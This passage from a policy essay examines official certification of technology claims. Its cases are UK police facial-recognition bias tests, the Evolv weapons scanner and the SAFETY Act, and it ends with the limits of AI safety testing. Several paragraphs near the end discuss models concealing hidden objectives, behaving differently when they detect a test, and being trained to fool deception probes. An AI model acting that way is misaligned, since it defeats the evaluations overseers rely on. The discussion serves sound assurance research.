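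The government also broadened its version of the claim. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2023), a factsheet from the ministry responsible for policing, accurately said that NPL had found no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity at the settings the police use. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) repeated the sentence and added age, citing the same study and the same 89% recognition rate.

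Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil-liberties group, overstated the result in the other direction. It said the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases", which the police could reduce by choosing the right settings. The racial imbalance at low thresholds was real, but the live tests showed little sign of a sex bias. At a threshold of 0.56, where false matches were most common, the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men.

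The most damaging criticism came in August 2025 from Pete Fussey, a professor who had earlier reviewed the Met's trials. He pointed out that the Met's conclusions rested on "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. He also complained that NPL had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the threshold the Met had since adopted. He was wrong about that, since NPL did test 0.64 and found no false matches there. This is good evidence that errors are rare at that setting, but it doesn't show who will be misidentified when they do happen.

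The cameras in use provided some evidence on that question. The Met reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces, and eight of the ten involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. That reply is reasonable, and the ethnic mix of the crowds and watchlists would also matter. But in 2023 the Met had said that a study with seven falsely matched people was large enough to reveal any difference.

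The official assurance also depends on the threshold police set. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reported that no law or formal policy requires a particular threshold, and Chiswick suggested that police might lower it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. In PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition*, the Home Office said it keeps no record of the settings each force uses, because forces publish them. A certifier could at least have made the threshold a condition of the certificate.

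Leaving the verdict to a court did not stop this sort of exaggeration either. In 2026, after the Met won a legal challenge to its use of the cameras, it said the judgment showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design" (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). A ruling that a policy is lawful is much narrower than a finding that the software is accurate.

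### The software for searching stored photographs

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with photographs taken at police stations. NPL tested this use in 2023 too, with the same NEC software. The correct person was the top match in all of about 4,000 searches. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a page on the police's own science website, Science and Technology in Policing, summarised this as "no demographic performance variation".

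That summary left out how favourable the conditions were. Every picture showed someone who was in the database, and NPL's staff generally retook any that were blurred or showed the subject with closed eyes. Mansfield warned that worse images might not give the same result. When NPL searched for people who were not in the database, the highest-scoring wrong matches again came mostly from pictures of Black participants.

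The Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, uses different software, made by Cognitec. NPL tested it with the images from 2022 and found large differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the share of searches that returned a false match when the person was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8 it was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%, against 0.4% for Black men. (Thresholds for different software are not comparable, so 0.8 here is not stricter than 0.64 on the live cameras.)

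The people at risk from these errors are those whose custody photographs come up as possible matches, not the person in the searched picture. They mostly belong to the same group as the person the police are looking for. NPL also found that the mix of people the police search for can have a larger effect on who comes up than the software's bias does.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the share of correct matches fell from 99.0% to 91.9%, and to 86.9% for Black people. The police had already faced this trade-off. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads,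 and the council reversed the order the following month.

The public learned of the test results on 4 December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not give the rates but linked to NPL's report, which did. The Home Office would not disclose the threshold the police used, but its summary said that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. In NPL's tests, the software did that only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, so the circumstances may not have been very limited.

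The Home Office's main defence was that results from stored-photograph searches (RFR) are intelligence, not evidence, and that trained staff check every possible match. Wilding and Boffey reported that, as of November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake. A year later the police inspectorate found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing The Guardian). The training had always included this disclaimer, but it had not reached everyone who acted on the results.

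Something similar has already happened with the replacement software. The Home Office's summary said that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". A few days later a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias", without mentioning the settings.

### Australia's age-check trial

In Australia, by contrast, the testers themselves drew a broad conclusion. A law in force since 10 December 2025 requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The government had commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial to test whether available tools could check people's ages, and chose a British certification body, the Age Check Certification Scheme, to run it. The final report, published in 2025, concluded that age checks can be done in Australia privately,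 efficiently and effectively.

That claim about feasibility covers several quite different methods. Checking an identity document can settle whether someone is 16, but estimating age from a face cannot, at least for people close to the limit. If an estimate is typically off by a year or more, it will often place a 15-year-old above the limit and a 16-year-old below it. A platform can set a safety margin and ask anyone near the limit for a second check, but the result then depends on that check and on how many people the platform sends to it.

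Ministers who cited the trial in support of the ban could therefore be right that the tools exist and still know little about how well the ban would work. The ban's success depends on which tools platforms choose, how strictly they set them, and how hard teenagers try to get round them. A product trial can't measure those things in advance, so the evidence has to come from enforcement.

### What publication made possible

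Supporters of publishing can reply that critics found the weaknesses in the police's claims by reading the published study. Fussey could cite the seven people falsely matched because Mansfield had published the number. If NPL had instead issued a certificate with the word "equitable" on it, nobody outside could have raised that objection to the Met's statement. The Minderoo Centre, a research group at Cambridge, welcomed the study as the independent testing that civil-society groups had asked for. It then used the results to criticise the Met's trials of 2016 to 2019, which had run at a threshold of 0.55, lower than any NPL tested.

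The stored-photograph software supports the same reply, because the trouble there came from not publishing. For more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias, forces kept running about 25,000 searches a month without the public knowing about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, didn't know either. It said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told, despite regular contact with the Home Office. Once the results were public, journalists soon uncovered the reversed threshold. In November 2026 the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), although it had already begun consulting on a new legal framework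 when it released the results.

New measurements can change what the police do as well as what they say. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after academics found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. If the cameras had been certified, the force might have found it easier to keep using them.

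This seems to me a good defence of publishing, but a poor defence of the assumption that a measurement stays a measurement.

South Wales Police announced the return of its cameras on the day the study appeared, and more than two years passed before the small number of errors became a public issue. Most people who hear a chief constable on the news don't have the time or the statistical training needed to correct an inflated claim.

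Testers could make their findings harder to inflate without certifying anything. They could state the smallest difference their study could reliably have detected. If NPL had written, beside its finding, that the study would usually miss a twofold difference in false matches, the Met could hardly have said that performance was the same. Testers could also put the number of errors next to every error rate, and name the threshold in the same sentence as the result.

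This approach requires governments to keep publishing. The Home Office took more than a year to release results that police chiefs already had, and the American testing centre, now called CAISI, has stopped publishing.

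## The case that early official backing entrenches weak claims

People who want the state to withhold its backing fear entrenchment, in which official backing makes a claim hard to dislodge even after evidence turns against it. They argue that endorsing a false claim is harder to correct than refusing to endorse a true one. An agency that refuses can change its decision next year, when better evidence arrives. But once it has endorsed a false claim, it has to persuade buyers, courts and other agencies to stop relying on that claim, and by then some of them have signed contracts. Waiting can also do harm, since people may go without a product that would have helped them, but that harm ends once the evidence is in.

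Some claims carry more of this risk than others. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is mainly concerned with "fragile assurance", a safety claim that outsiders cannot check or that the kind of evidence offered cannot support. A fragile claim can still be true. The paper's leading example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals its objectives during a test can give the same answers as one with no hidden objectives.

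They also describe an audit gap between the access to a model that a legal claim requires and the access outside checkers have. They found one in each of the seven AI laws and guidelines they examined most closely, at least for the most serious claims. They think ordinary tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias. They want governments to say explicitly how little some evidence can establish, and to ask for narrower claims if better evidence isn't available, which is a milder position than refusing to endorse anything.

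### Counting the same evidence twice

A claim can become entrenched because people cite the official finding instead of the data behind it. An agency reads a developer's test results and announces that the system is safe. Journalists and buyers then quote the agency, and after a while few remember that the agency had no data of its own. People cited a 2017 crash-rate finding by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, for two years before outsiders could check the figures.

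Suppose the odds that a system is safe are 1 to 1. The developer publishes data that are three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An agency then rereads the same data and agrees with the developer. Its finding adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 75%. But people who mistake the finding for new evidence of equal weight multiply the odds by three again, to 9 to 1, or 90%.

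The error grows if a second agency adopts the first one's finding. The error also weakens the effect of later evidence, such as an independent study that is as strong as the developer's data but supports the opposite conclusion.

| What people learn, in order | Probability of safety, counting each piece of evidence once | Probability of safety, counting each finding as new evidence |
|---|---|---|
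| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| The developer's data | 75% | 75% |
| An agency endorses the same data | 75% | 90% |
| A second agency adopts that finding | 75% | 96% |
| An independent study contradicts the data | 50% | 90% |

After the independent study, a careful reader is back to even odds that the system is safe and would probably want more testing before buying. Everyone else still thinks it is very likely safe, and would need three such studies to come down to even odds.

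This is a worst case, because the agency in the example has no information of its own. An agency that runs its own tests adds evidence. If those tests would pass 90% of safe systems and 45% of unsafe ones, regardless of the developer's data, a pass doubles the odds that the system is safe and raises the probability from 75% to about 86%. A reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the agency tested the system or only read the file.

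### What the SAFETY Act gives a seller

Official backing can also change how the law treats a product, which can make a mistaken finding harder to expose. The SAFETY Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002, protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology from some of the cost of lawsuits, so that fear of being sued doesn't keep useful products off the market. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides which products qualify. It has approved more than 1,000, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Deep Dive on The SAFETY Act*. DHS's *Approved Technologies* includes explosives detectors, an anthrax test for mailrooms and the Houston Astros' stadium security programme.

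There are three levels of protection. A developmental designation covers a product while its seller is still collecting evidence that it works, usually for no more than three years. An ordinary designation caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry, but only for claims arising from an act of terrorism. Certification adds a legal defence that courts developed for companies building equipment to government specifications.

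DHS expects more evidence at higher levels. As a rough guideline, its *FAQs* suggest a developmental designation for a product that nobody has tested or used in the field, a designation for one with some record of use, and certification for one with substantial use. Experts from government, national laboratories and universities review the applications. The office that runs the scheme doesn't accept product samples, so the reviewers depend heavily on information from the seller.

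Certification shifts the burden of proof heavily onto the victim. Under *6 C.F.R. Part 25* (reproduced by Chan Robles), a court presumes that the seller's defence applies. A victim of an attack can overcome this presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's submissions to DHS. Proof that the product didn't work would not be enough. The long-standing English presumption that computers work correctly puts a similar, though weaker, burden on people who dispute computer evidence. No court had tested the American protections as of July 2024 (National Law Review, 2024), so nobody knows how strictly judges would apply them.

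A cap on liability reduces what the seller can lose from a defect. It can also slow the release of evidence that might lead an agency to change its mind. Lawsuits are one of the main ways a company's internal test results become public, because courts can order the company to hand them over. If victims can recover no more than a fixed sum, fewer lawyers will find a difficult case worth bringing, and fewer documents will come out.

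A finding can also spread to products that the agency has examined less closely. DHS may consider evidence that a new product is substantially equivalent to one it has already designated, and American regulators clear many medical devices similarly. This saves sellers from repeating tests, and it works well if the evidence for the original product was good. If that evidence was weak, the second product's approval rests on it too, and a third product can then rely on the second. An agency that discovered its mistake would then have several approvals to reconsider, and each seller would have a reason to object.

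One authority's endorsement may lead others to add their own. One criterion for SAFETY Act designation is whether a federal, state or local official has found the technology appropriate for its anti-terrorism purpose. Under a procurement rule in the Federal Register (2009), federal agencies buying such technology are to judge whether it is appropriate for protection under the Act and, if so, pass that judgement to DHS. Suppose a purchasing office does this after reading the seller's brochure. DHS counts the office's view towards designation, and the designation then reassures the next purchasing office. Each official has followed a sensible rule, but two public bodies now vouch for the product on the basis of a brochure. The European approvals of Tesla's system that followed the Dutch approval raise the same problem.

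To prevent misunderstanding, DHS tells sellers in its answers to applicants that neither designation nor certification is an endorsement and that any reference to the Act must not mislead, but these sellers are the companies with the most to gain from ignoring the warning.

### How weak standards pass into later laws

Seth and Sankarapu think something similar happens to standards of evidence. They describe an "incentive gradient" of three pressures: developers want to release products quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and evaluators prefer methods they can carry out. Even without coordination among these groups, all three pressures favour testing a model's outward behaviour over the slower work of examining its internal computations.

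When a law accepts behavioural tests as sufficient evidence, developers and evaluators build their procedures around it. Drafters of the next law can then copy an established practice, which is easier than asking for evidence that few people know how to produce. The later law makes the practice look even more settled.

Proponents of this view take their main example from California. The vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required outside checks on a developer's safety measures and a way to shut a model down. Its successor, SB 53, still calls for developers to address catastrophic risks, but relies mostly on their own disclosures. Illinois is a partial counterexample because it added independent audits to California's approach, although its auditors may only check whether developers follow their own plans.

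Seth and Sankarapu offer the loop as a reason to expect the gap to persist, but they state that it is not a proven cause. They have no measurements over time that show the gap widening. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments in their inventory against the original legal texts and used secondary sources for the others. The hypothesis is plausible, but a few more laws like the one in Illinois would count against it.

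An agency may also defend a finding because the finding is its own. Officials who withdraw an approval usually have to admit that they or their colleagues made a mistake, and they may face complaints from companies that invested because of the approval. They may therefore ask for stronger evidence to reverse a decision than they needed to make it. This is hard to prove in any one case, since an agency that stands by a finding may simply believe it is right. It would be easier to detect if agencies said in advance what evidence would lead them to withdraw an approval.

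### The Evolv weapons scanner

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanner senses the size, shape and composition of objects with low-frequency electromagnetic fields and uses software to determine whether they are weapons. Evolv promised that people could walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. Its chief executive, Peter George, said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

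DHS designated Evolv's Express under the SAFETY Act on 29 March 2022, listing it as a "non-conventional Walk-Through Metal Detector" for finding concealed metal weapons. That description was much more modest than Evolv's own. The company publicly insisted that Express was not a metal detector. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, later called this "solely a marketing distinction" in a complaint quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

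Evolv gave a stronger impression when it announced the designation, saying that designated technologies had undergone "rigorous use and review" to meet or exceed DHS's performance standards. On an earnings call soon afterwards, George cited the designation and a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of a public university in Mississippi, as "further validation of our technological and market lead".

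NCS4 had tested Express in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. Its public report gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. There was also a private report, which the trade publication IPVM obtained through a freedom of information request and shared with the BBC. The BBC's *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the private score for large knives was 1.3 out of 3, and that Express missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs.

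Express missed large knives in ten of 24 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 63%. Even with that uncertainty, the result rules out the claim that Express detects all large knives. The evaluators recommended "full transparency to potential customers", but the public report left that recommendation out.

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes why the public score looked so good. Evolv paid for the test and helped write its criteria, many of which covered features such as working lights, so a scanner could miss knives and still get a high average. Evolv's staff commented on at least 14 drafts and marked passages about knives for deletion. On the day the report came out, an Evolv vice-president called NCS4 a "fully independent third party". NCS4 replied that Evolv's edits were only suggestions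 and that it had changed no individual ratings to suit the company. It also said its reports were "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which few readers would have guessed from Evolv's descriptions of them.

The private knife results already existed when DHS made its decision, but outsiders don't know whether DHS saw them because the regulation keeps applications confidential. Even if DHS did see them, the designation may have been reasonable for its own purpose, since a detector that misses some knives could still be useful against an attacker with a rifle.

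The school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools in March 2022. On 31 October a student carried a large knife into Proctor High School and stabbed another student several times. According to BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*, a source who had seen the security footage said the attacker had walked through an Evolv scanner. The district replaced the high school's scanners with ten ordinary metal detectors. It kept the Evolv scanners in its other 12 schools because, the superintendent said, it could not afford to replace them. Staff at those schools later found three more knives on students, each time because someone had reported it.

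After the stabbing, officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. At that rate, staff have to search many harmless bags, and Evolv loses most of its advantage over a metal detector. Evolv later introduced a setting meant to catch more knives but warned schools that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

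Evolv has said that its Express scanners have "detected and stopped" more than 355,000 weapons since 2022, according to the watchdog group Truth in Advertising. If accurate, the figure suggests that the scanners find a lot of weapons, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how many weapons they missed.

Evolv also claimed official backing that it did not have. In February 2024 it said that Britain's National Protective Security Authority was among the testers that had found Express highly effective. The BBC discovered that the authority doesn't do this kind of testing, and Evolv changed the wording after speaking to it, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

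### The FTC's action and what followed

On 26 November 2024 the FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to sue Evolv and, at the same time, to settle the case. One of the complaint's two counts concerned claims about what Express could do, including that it would detect all weapons and cut labour costs by 70%. The other concerned the NCS4 report. In a concurring statement, Commissioner Ferguson (2024) explained that the FTC alleged Evolv had advertised independent validation without disclosing that it had helped design the test and worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings.

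A court approved the settlement on 5 December, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the order, which requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence before it makes claims about detection, false alarms or test results. Evolv also had to let schools that signed up between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel their contracts, unless they had run a pilot of at least 30 days beforehand, bought 15 or more scanners, or later bought more. Utica's board had bought its scanners in March 2022, so the district may not have qualified.

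Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology, Gizmodo reported. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that many customers stayed and that the company hoped to rebuild trust under a new chief executive. Some Utah schools reported problems with the scanners, while others valued them as a deterrent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*.

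The settlement did not mention the SAFETY Act designation, which runs until 31 March 2027. On 7 January 2025, a month after the court order, DHS approved a second Evolv product, an AI bag scanner called eXpedite. DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists that approval for about three years instead of the usual five, so the approval may have been a developmental designation. In June 2026 Evolv (2026) announced that eXpedite had received designation and that both of its main products now had federal recognition.

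In August 2026, Evolv's *Third-Party Testing* page still presented DHS's designation of Express as "validating its reliability at detecting concealed weapons". That description is hard to reconcile with DHS's position that designation is not an endorsement. Evolv was using it even after another federal agency had obtained an order against unsupported claims about detection.

The case is strong evidence that companies cite official acts as proof of more than those acts establish, but much weaker evidence for the other mechanisms. The SAFETY Act covers only terrorism, so it offered no obvious protection against a claim over a school stabbing, and Htoo's lawyers sued Evolv in 2023 (Louisville Public Media, 2023). Utica's board bought its scanners in the same month as the designation, so the designation probably had little influence on the purchase. Schools also had ordinary reasons to keep the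 scanners, such as the cost of replacing them, and such reasons can keep a product in use even without official backing.

### What critics of withholding reply

Supporters of certification can also cite the Evolv case. No public body had set a minimum detection rate for school weapons scanners or measured Express against one. School boards had to rely on either the company's brochure or a report the company had helped edit. A certifier that tested scanners with ordinary hunting knives, and failed those that missed ten out of 24, would have protected school boards better than official silence did. If the state refuses to certify, developers will still make claims, and buyers will still need a way to judge them.

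Defenders of withholding endorsement can argue that a state has other ways to check claims. The FTC, for example, forced Evolv to back up its advertising without ever certifying its scanner. But it acted two years after the Utica stabbing and could give schools only a limited right to leave their contracts. Policing false claims is a useful supplement to testing, but it usually begins after people have relied on those claims.

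Another reply is that an official record gives critics something to challenge. IPVM got the knife results because NCS4 belongs to a public university and had to answer requests for its records. A private laboratory could have kept both reports to itself. Officials can also revoke a formal status, which nobody can do to a rumour that a product is safe. In 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew accreditation from four testing laboratories in China after finding unreliable and falsified results, according to CPSC's *US Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches Crackdown on Fake Safety Labels*. This reply is convincing where the record is open, but much less so for SAFETY Act applications, which outsiders can't read.

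Seth and Sankarapu themselves raise a further difficulty, which is that regulators in other fields often require companies to follow a sound process because nobody can prove that the outcome will be safe. A government that waited for proof about advanced AI might wait indefinitely while companies sold the systems anyway. This seems to be the most serious problem for the view that states should withhold backing, and defenders of that view would have to say how much evidence is enough.

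### The questions that divide the three positions

Much of the disagreement depends on what current tests can detect. Delaying certification deprives buyers of useful information if the tests catch most unsafe systems. But if they miss the most serious dangers, even a careful certifier will pass unsafe systems, and publishing the scores will do little to help readers judge the risk.

It also matters whether outsiders can check the evidence behind an approval. Unless the agency publishes its file, they have to guess whether it collected new data or only reread the developer's, and they may count the same evidence twice.

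The case for publishing results without a verdict depends heavily on how people interpret official acts. The British police forces that turned "no statistically significant difference" into "the same" show how published results can be overstated, and Evolv's use of its designation shows that narrow approvals carry a similar risk. Certification does too, if buyers mistake a modest certificate for a general promise of safety.

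All three approaches need an evaluator, and they become less reliable if the evaluator depends on the company for money, access or test criteria. A government agency can lack independence too, since it may have reasons to please an industry or its own ministers.

The argument for withholding endorsement depends on how often and how quickly governments correct their errors. Backing a claim early is a fairly small risk if an agency can withdraw a mistaken approval within a few months and the people who relied on it notice. The case for waiting is much stronger if corrections take decades or reach only a few of those people.

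## Can today's tests support the claims being certified?

A test can settle whether an AI system can do something. If a model finds a real security flaw in a program even once, under fair conditions, it has that capability, however often it fails on other attempts. Tests can also support a claim that errors are rarer than some limit, if the tester runs enough trials. They give much weaker support to a claim that a system has no harmful tendency, because a clean record could mean either that the tendency is absent or that the tests failed to bring it out.

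Seth and Sankarapu make roughly the same distinction when they separate limits on bias from the absence of hidden objectives. The absence of a capability falls somewhere between the two. If a tester can't get dangerous help from a model, the model may be unable to give it, or the tester may not have been persistent enough. Unfortunately, the public mostly wants to hear about absences. For example, a parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares more about what it will never do than about its abilities.

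### What a clean record rules out

A chatbot that gets through 1,000 safety trials without a failure could still have a failure rate well above zero. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has caused no deaths so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged them to use the rule of three, a formula that the statistician James Hanley described in 1983.

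If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This approximation is good enough for more than about 30 trials. If the true failure rate were higher, the tester would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

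| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

So the chatbot that passed 1,000 trials without a failure could still fail 3,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day. To claim a failure rate of one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

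The bound is a worst case and makes a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a hospital has a system that is known to fail 0.5% of the time, and a supplier offers a new one that has completed 300 trials without a failure. The bound for the new system is 1%, so a cautious hospital would keep the old one. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the trials, the new system's expected rate is only about 0.33%, and switching would probably reduce failures. The paper recommends starting from existing knowledge, such as the record of similar products, and being "candid" about the uncertainty instead of conservative. A certifier could follow this advice by publishing both the bound and the expected rate.

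### Why the rule is hard to apply to general-purpose models

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. In the British test of police cameras, the software made no false matches in about 4,000 passes at a threshold of 0.64. Under the rule, the true rate against that study's very long watchlist could still be as high as 0.075%. But the passes were not independent, because they came from only 405 people, and a face that resembles someone on a watchlist will tend to do so on every pass. Counting people instead of passes raises the limit tenfold, to about 0.74%.

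A chatbot's test set can have the same weakness. Suppose a tester writes 50 scenarios and rewords each one 20 times. If the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the tester has 50 independent trials, not 1,000, and a clean record leaves open a failure rate of 6%. In practice, wording matters somewhat. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites earlier work in which small changes of wording or format switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. The effective number of trials is then somewhere between 50 and 1,000, but a model that passed with one wording may fail with another.

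Making tests resemble real use is even harder. The maker of a braking system can at least record ordinary driving and draw test cases from the recordings. Nobody has a comparable list of what people will do with a general-purpose model, which may spend hours on a task, read documents its developer has never seen, and operate other software. Some users will also search for requests that make the model fail and share the ones they find. A failure rate measured on typical requests doesn't apply to those users. Strictly speaking, testers also have to restart their count of trials without a failure for each new version of the model.

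Harmful tendencies are also hard to test for because models may behave differently when they detect a test, and running more trials doesn't solve this. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some harmful tendency, and that a model with the tendency would show it in one trial out of a hundred. After 300 clean trials, the probability that the model has it falls to about 0.5%. Now suppose that half of all models with the tendency would never show it under test. The same 300 trials lower the probability only to about 5.5%, and a million more could not lower it below about 5.3%. How much an evaluator learns depends almost entirely on the assumption that the fraction is half, and the trials provide no evidence for that assumption.

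### Laws that assume more access than checkers have

Assurance is fragile if outsiders can't repeat the developer's checks, and their ability to do so depends on their access to the model. Seth and Sankarapu rank that access on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, a checker can only question the model and read its answers. The second level adds documents, the third adds partial access to the model's internal workings, the fourth adds full access to the model and its training, and the fifth adds the special access that a state can demand by law. The audit gap is the distance on this scale between the access that a legal instrument's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent checkers can routinely get.

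They applied the scale to 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary guidelines, a vetoed bill and AI companies' own safety frameworks. They compared the access each instrument needs with the highest level that outside evaluators such as UK AISI routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They coded an instrument green if independent checking is already feasible, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if the access it needs isn't in use at scale. Sixteen were amber, three were red, and one was part green and part amber. They left the last, a United Nations resolution, uncoded.

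| Instrument | Access that the accepted evidence assumes | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43 (high-risk systems) | Documents, and partly the model's internal workings | Red |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Questions and answers, plus documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Questions and answers, plus documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Questions and answers | Green for narrow claims, amber for the rest |

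The red rating for the first group of EU articles covers the rules on both conformity assessment and human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but the article doesn't define how accurate an explanation has to be. A developer might satisfy the law with a picture that highlights the words or pixels that apparently influenced a decision, even if the picture doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

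AI Verify combines software tests with a questionnaire about how a company governs its AI. It has a partly green rating because it attempts less than the other schemes. Its tests cover properties such as bias on chosen measures and robustness to specified inputs, and outsiders can rerun them. It doesn't measure hidden objectives, and Seth and Sankarapu coded that part amber. This supports the argument for narrow certificates, since the only scheme outsiders can partly check is also the one that stays closest to what tests can show.

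Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding involves a good deal of judgement. Their inventory lists the same access requirements for Article 55 and SB 53, but codes Article 55 amber and SB 53 red. The difference comes from their reading of SB 53, which requires developers to report on catastrophic risk. They think such a report presupposes that the developer can establish that its model has no hidden objectives. Someone who read the law as requiring only an honest account of the developer's own assessment would probably have chosen amber. Their appendix also refers to four red entries, although the inventory contains three.

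Their main result, that no instrument is rated green for all its claims, holds when they recode the five most debatable entries. But this is partly due to how they set up the exercise. If independent checkers can't verify the absence of hidden objectives anywhere, any instrument that they read as covering hidden objectives will show a gap. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of testing than about which law is better.

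They propose looking inside the model as well. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that searches a model's internal activity for a pattern associated with some behaviour. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only 100 responses in a million were deceptive, a probe would catch nearly all of them but also wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. The researchers also had access to the model's internal activity and to known examples of deception, which outside checkers usually lack.

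Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a trial scheme in which a developer's claim must pass three kinds of internal test. An independent checker would repeat the tests in a secure computing environment, using thresholds that neither side could lower, and publish the result even if the claim failed. They think the simpler tests are already practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The full set is still out of reach for models with more than 400 billion parameters. They recognise that developers might train models to look good on the probes.

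### A proposal to certify a stated failure rate

In April 2026, Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published a two-stage scheme meant to make certification meaningful for claims that tests can support. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the system must cope with. The developer then has to show statistically that the system's failure rate within that range is no higher than the limit.

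Levy and Perl want to keep these stages apart because the first is a value judgement. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for getting around quickly. Engineers can't derive that number, and a developer shouldn't choose it for itself. Once the number is on record, anyone can retest the system and confirm or refute the certificate. The developer must also have the system retested after any material update.

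The scheme could also have a stated false-pass rate, which the CE marking lacks. If the authority requires 99% confidence, a system whose true failure rate exceeds the limit should pass at most 1% of the time, provided the method's assumptions hold.

The case study is an automatic emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. The authority borrows aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour of operation, and divides it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor, weighted by how often drivers will encounter each.

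The developer then takes a picture in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many randomly disturbed copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the developer can use the curve to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. It repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is below the limit.

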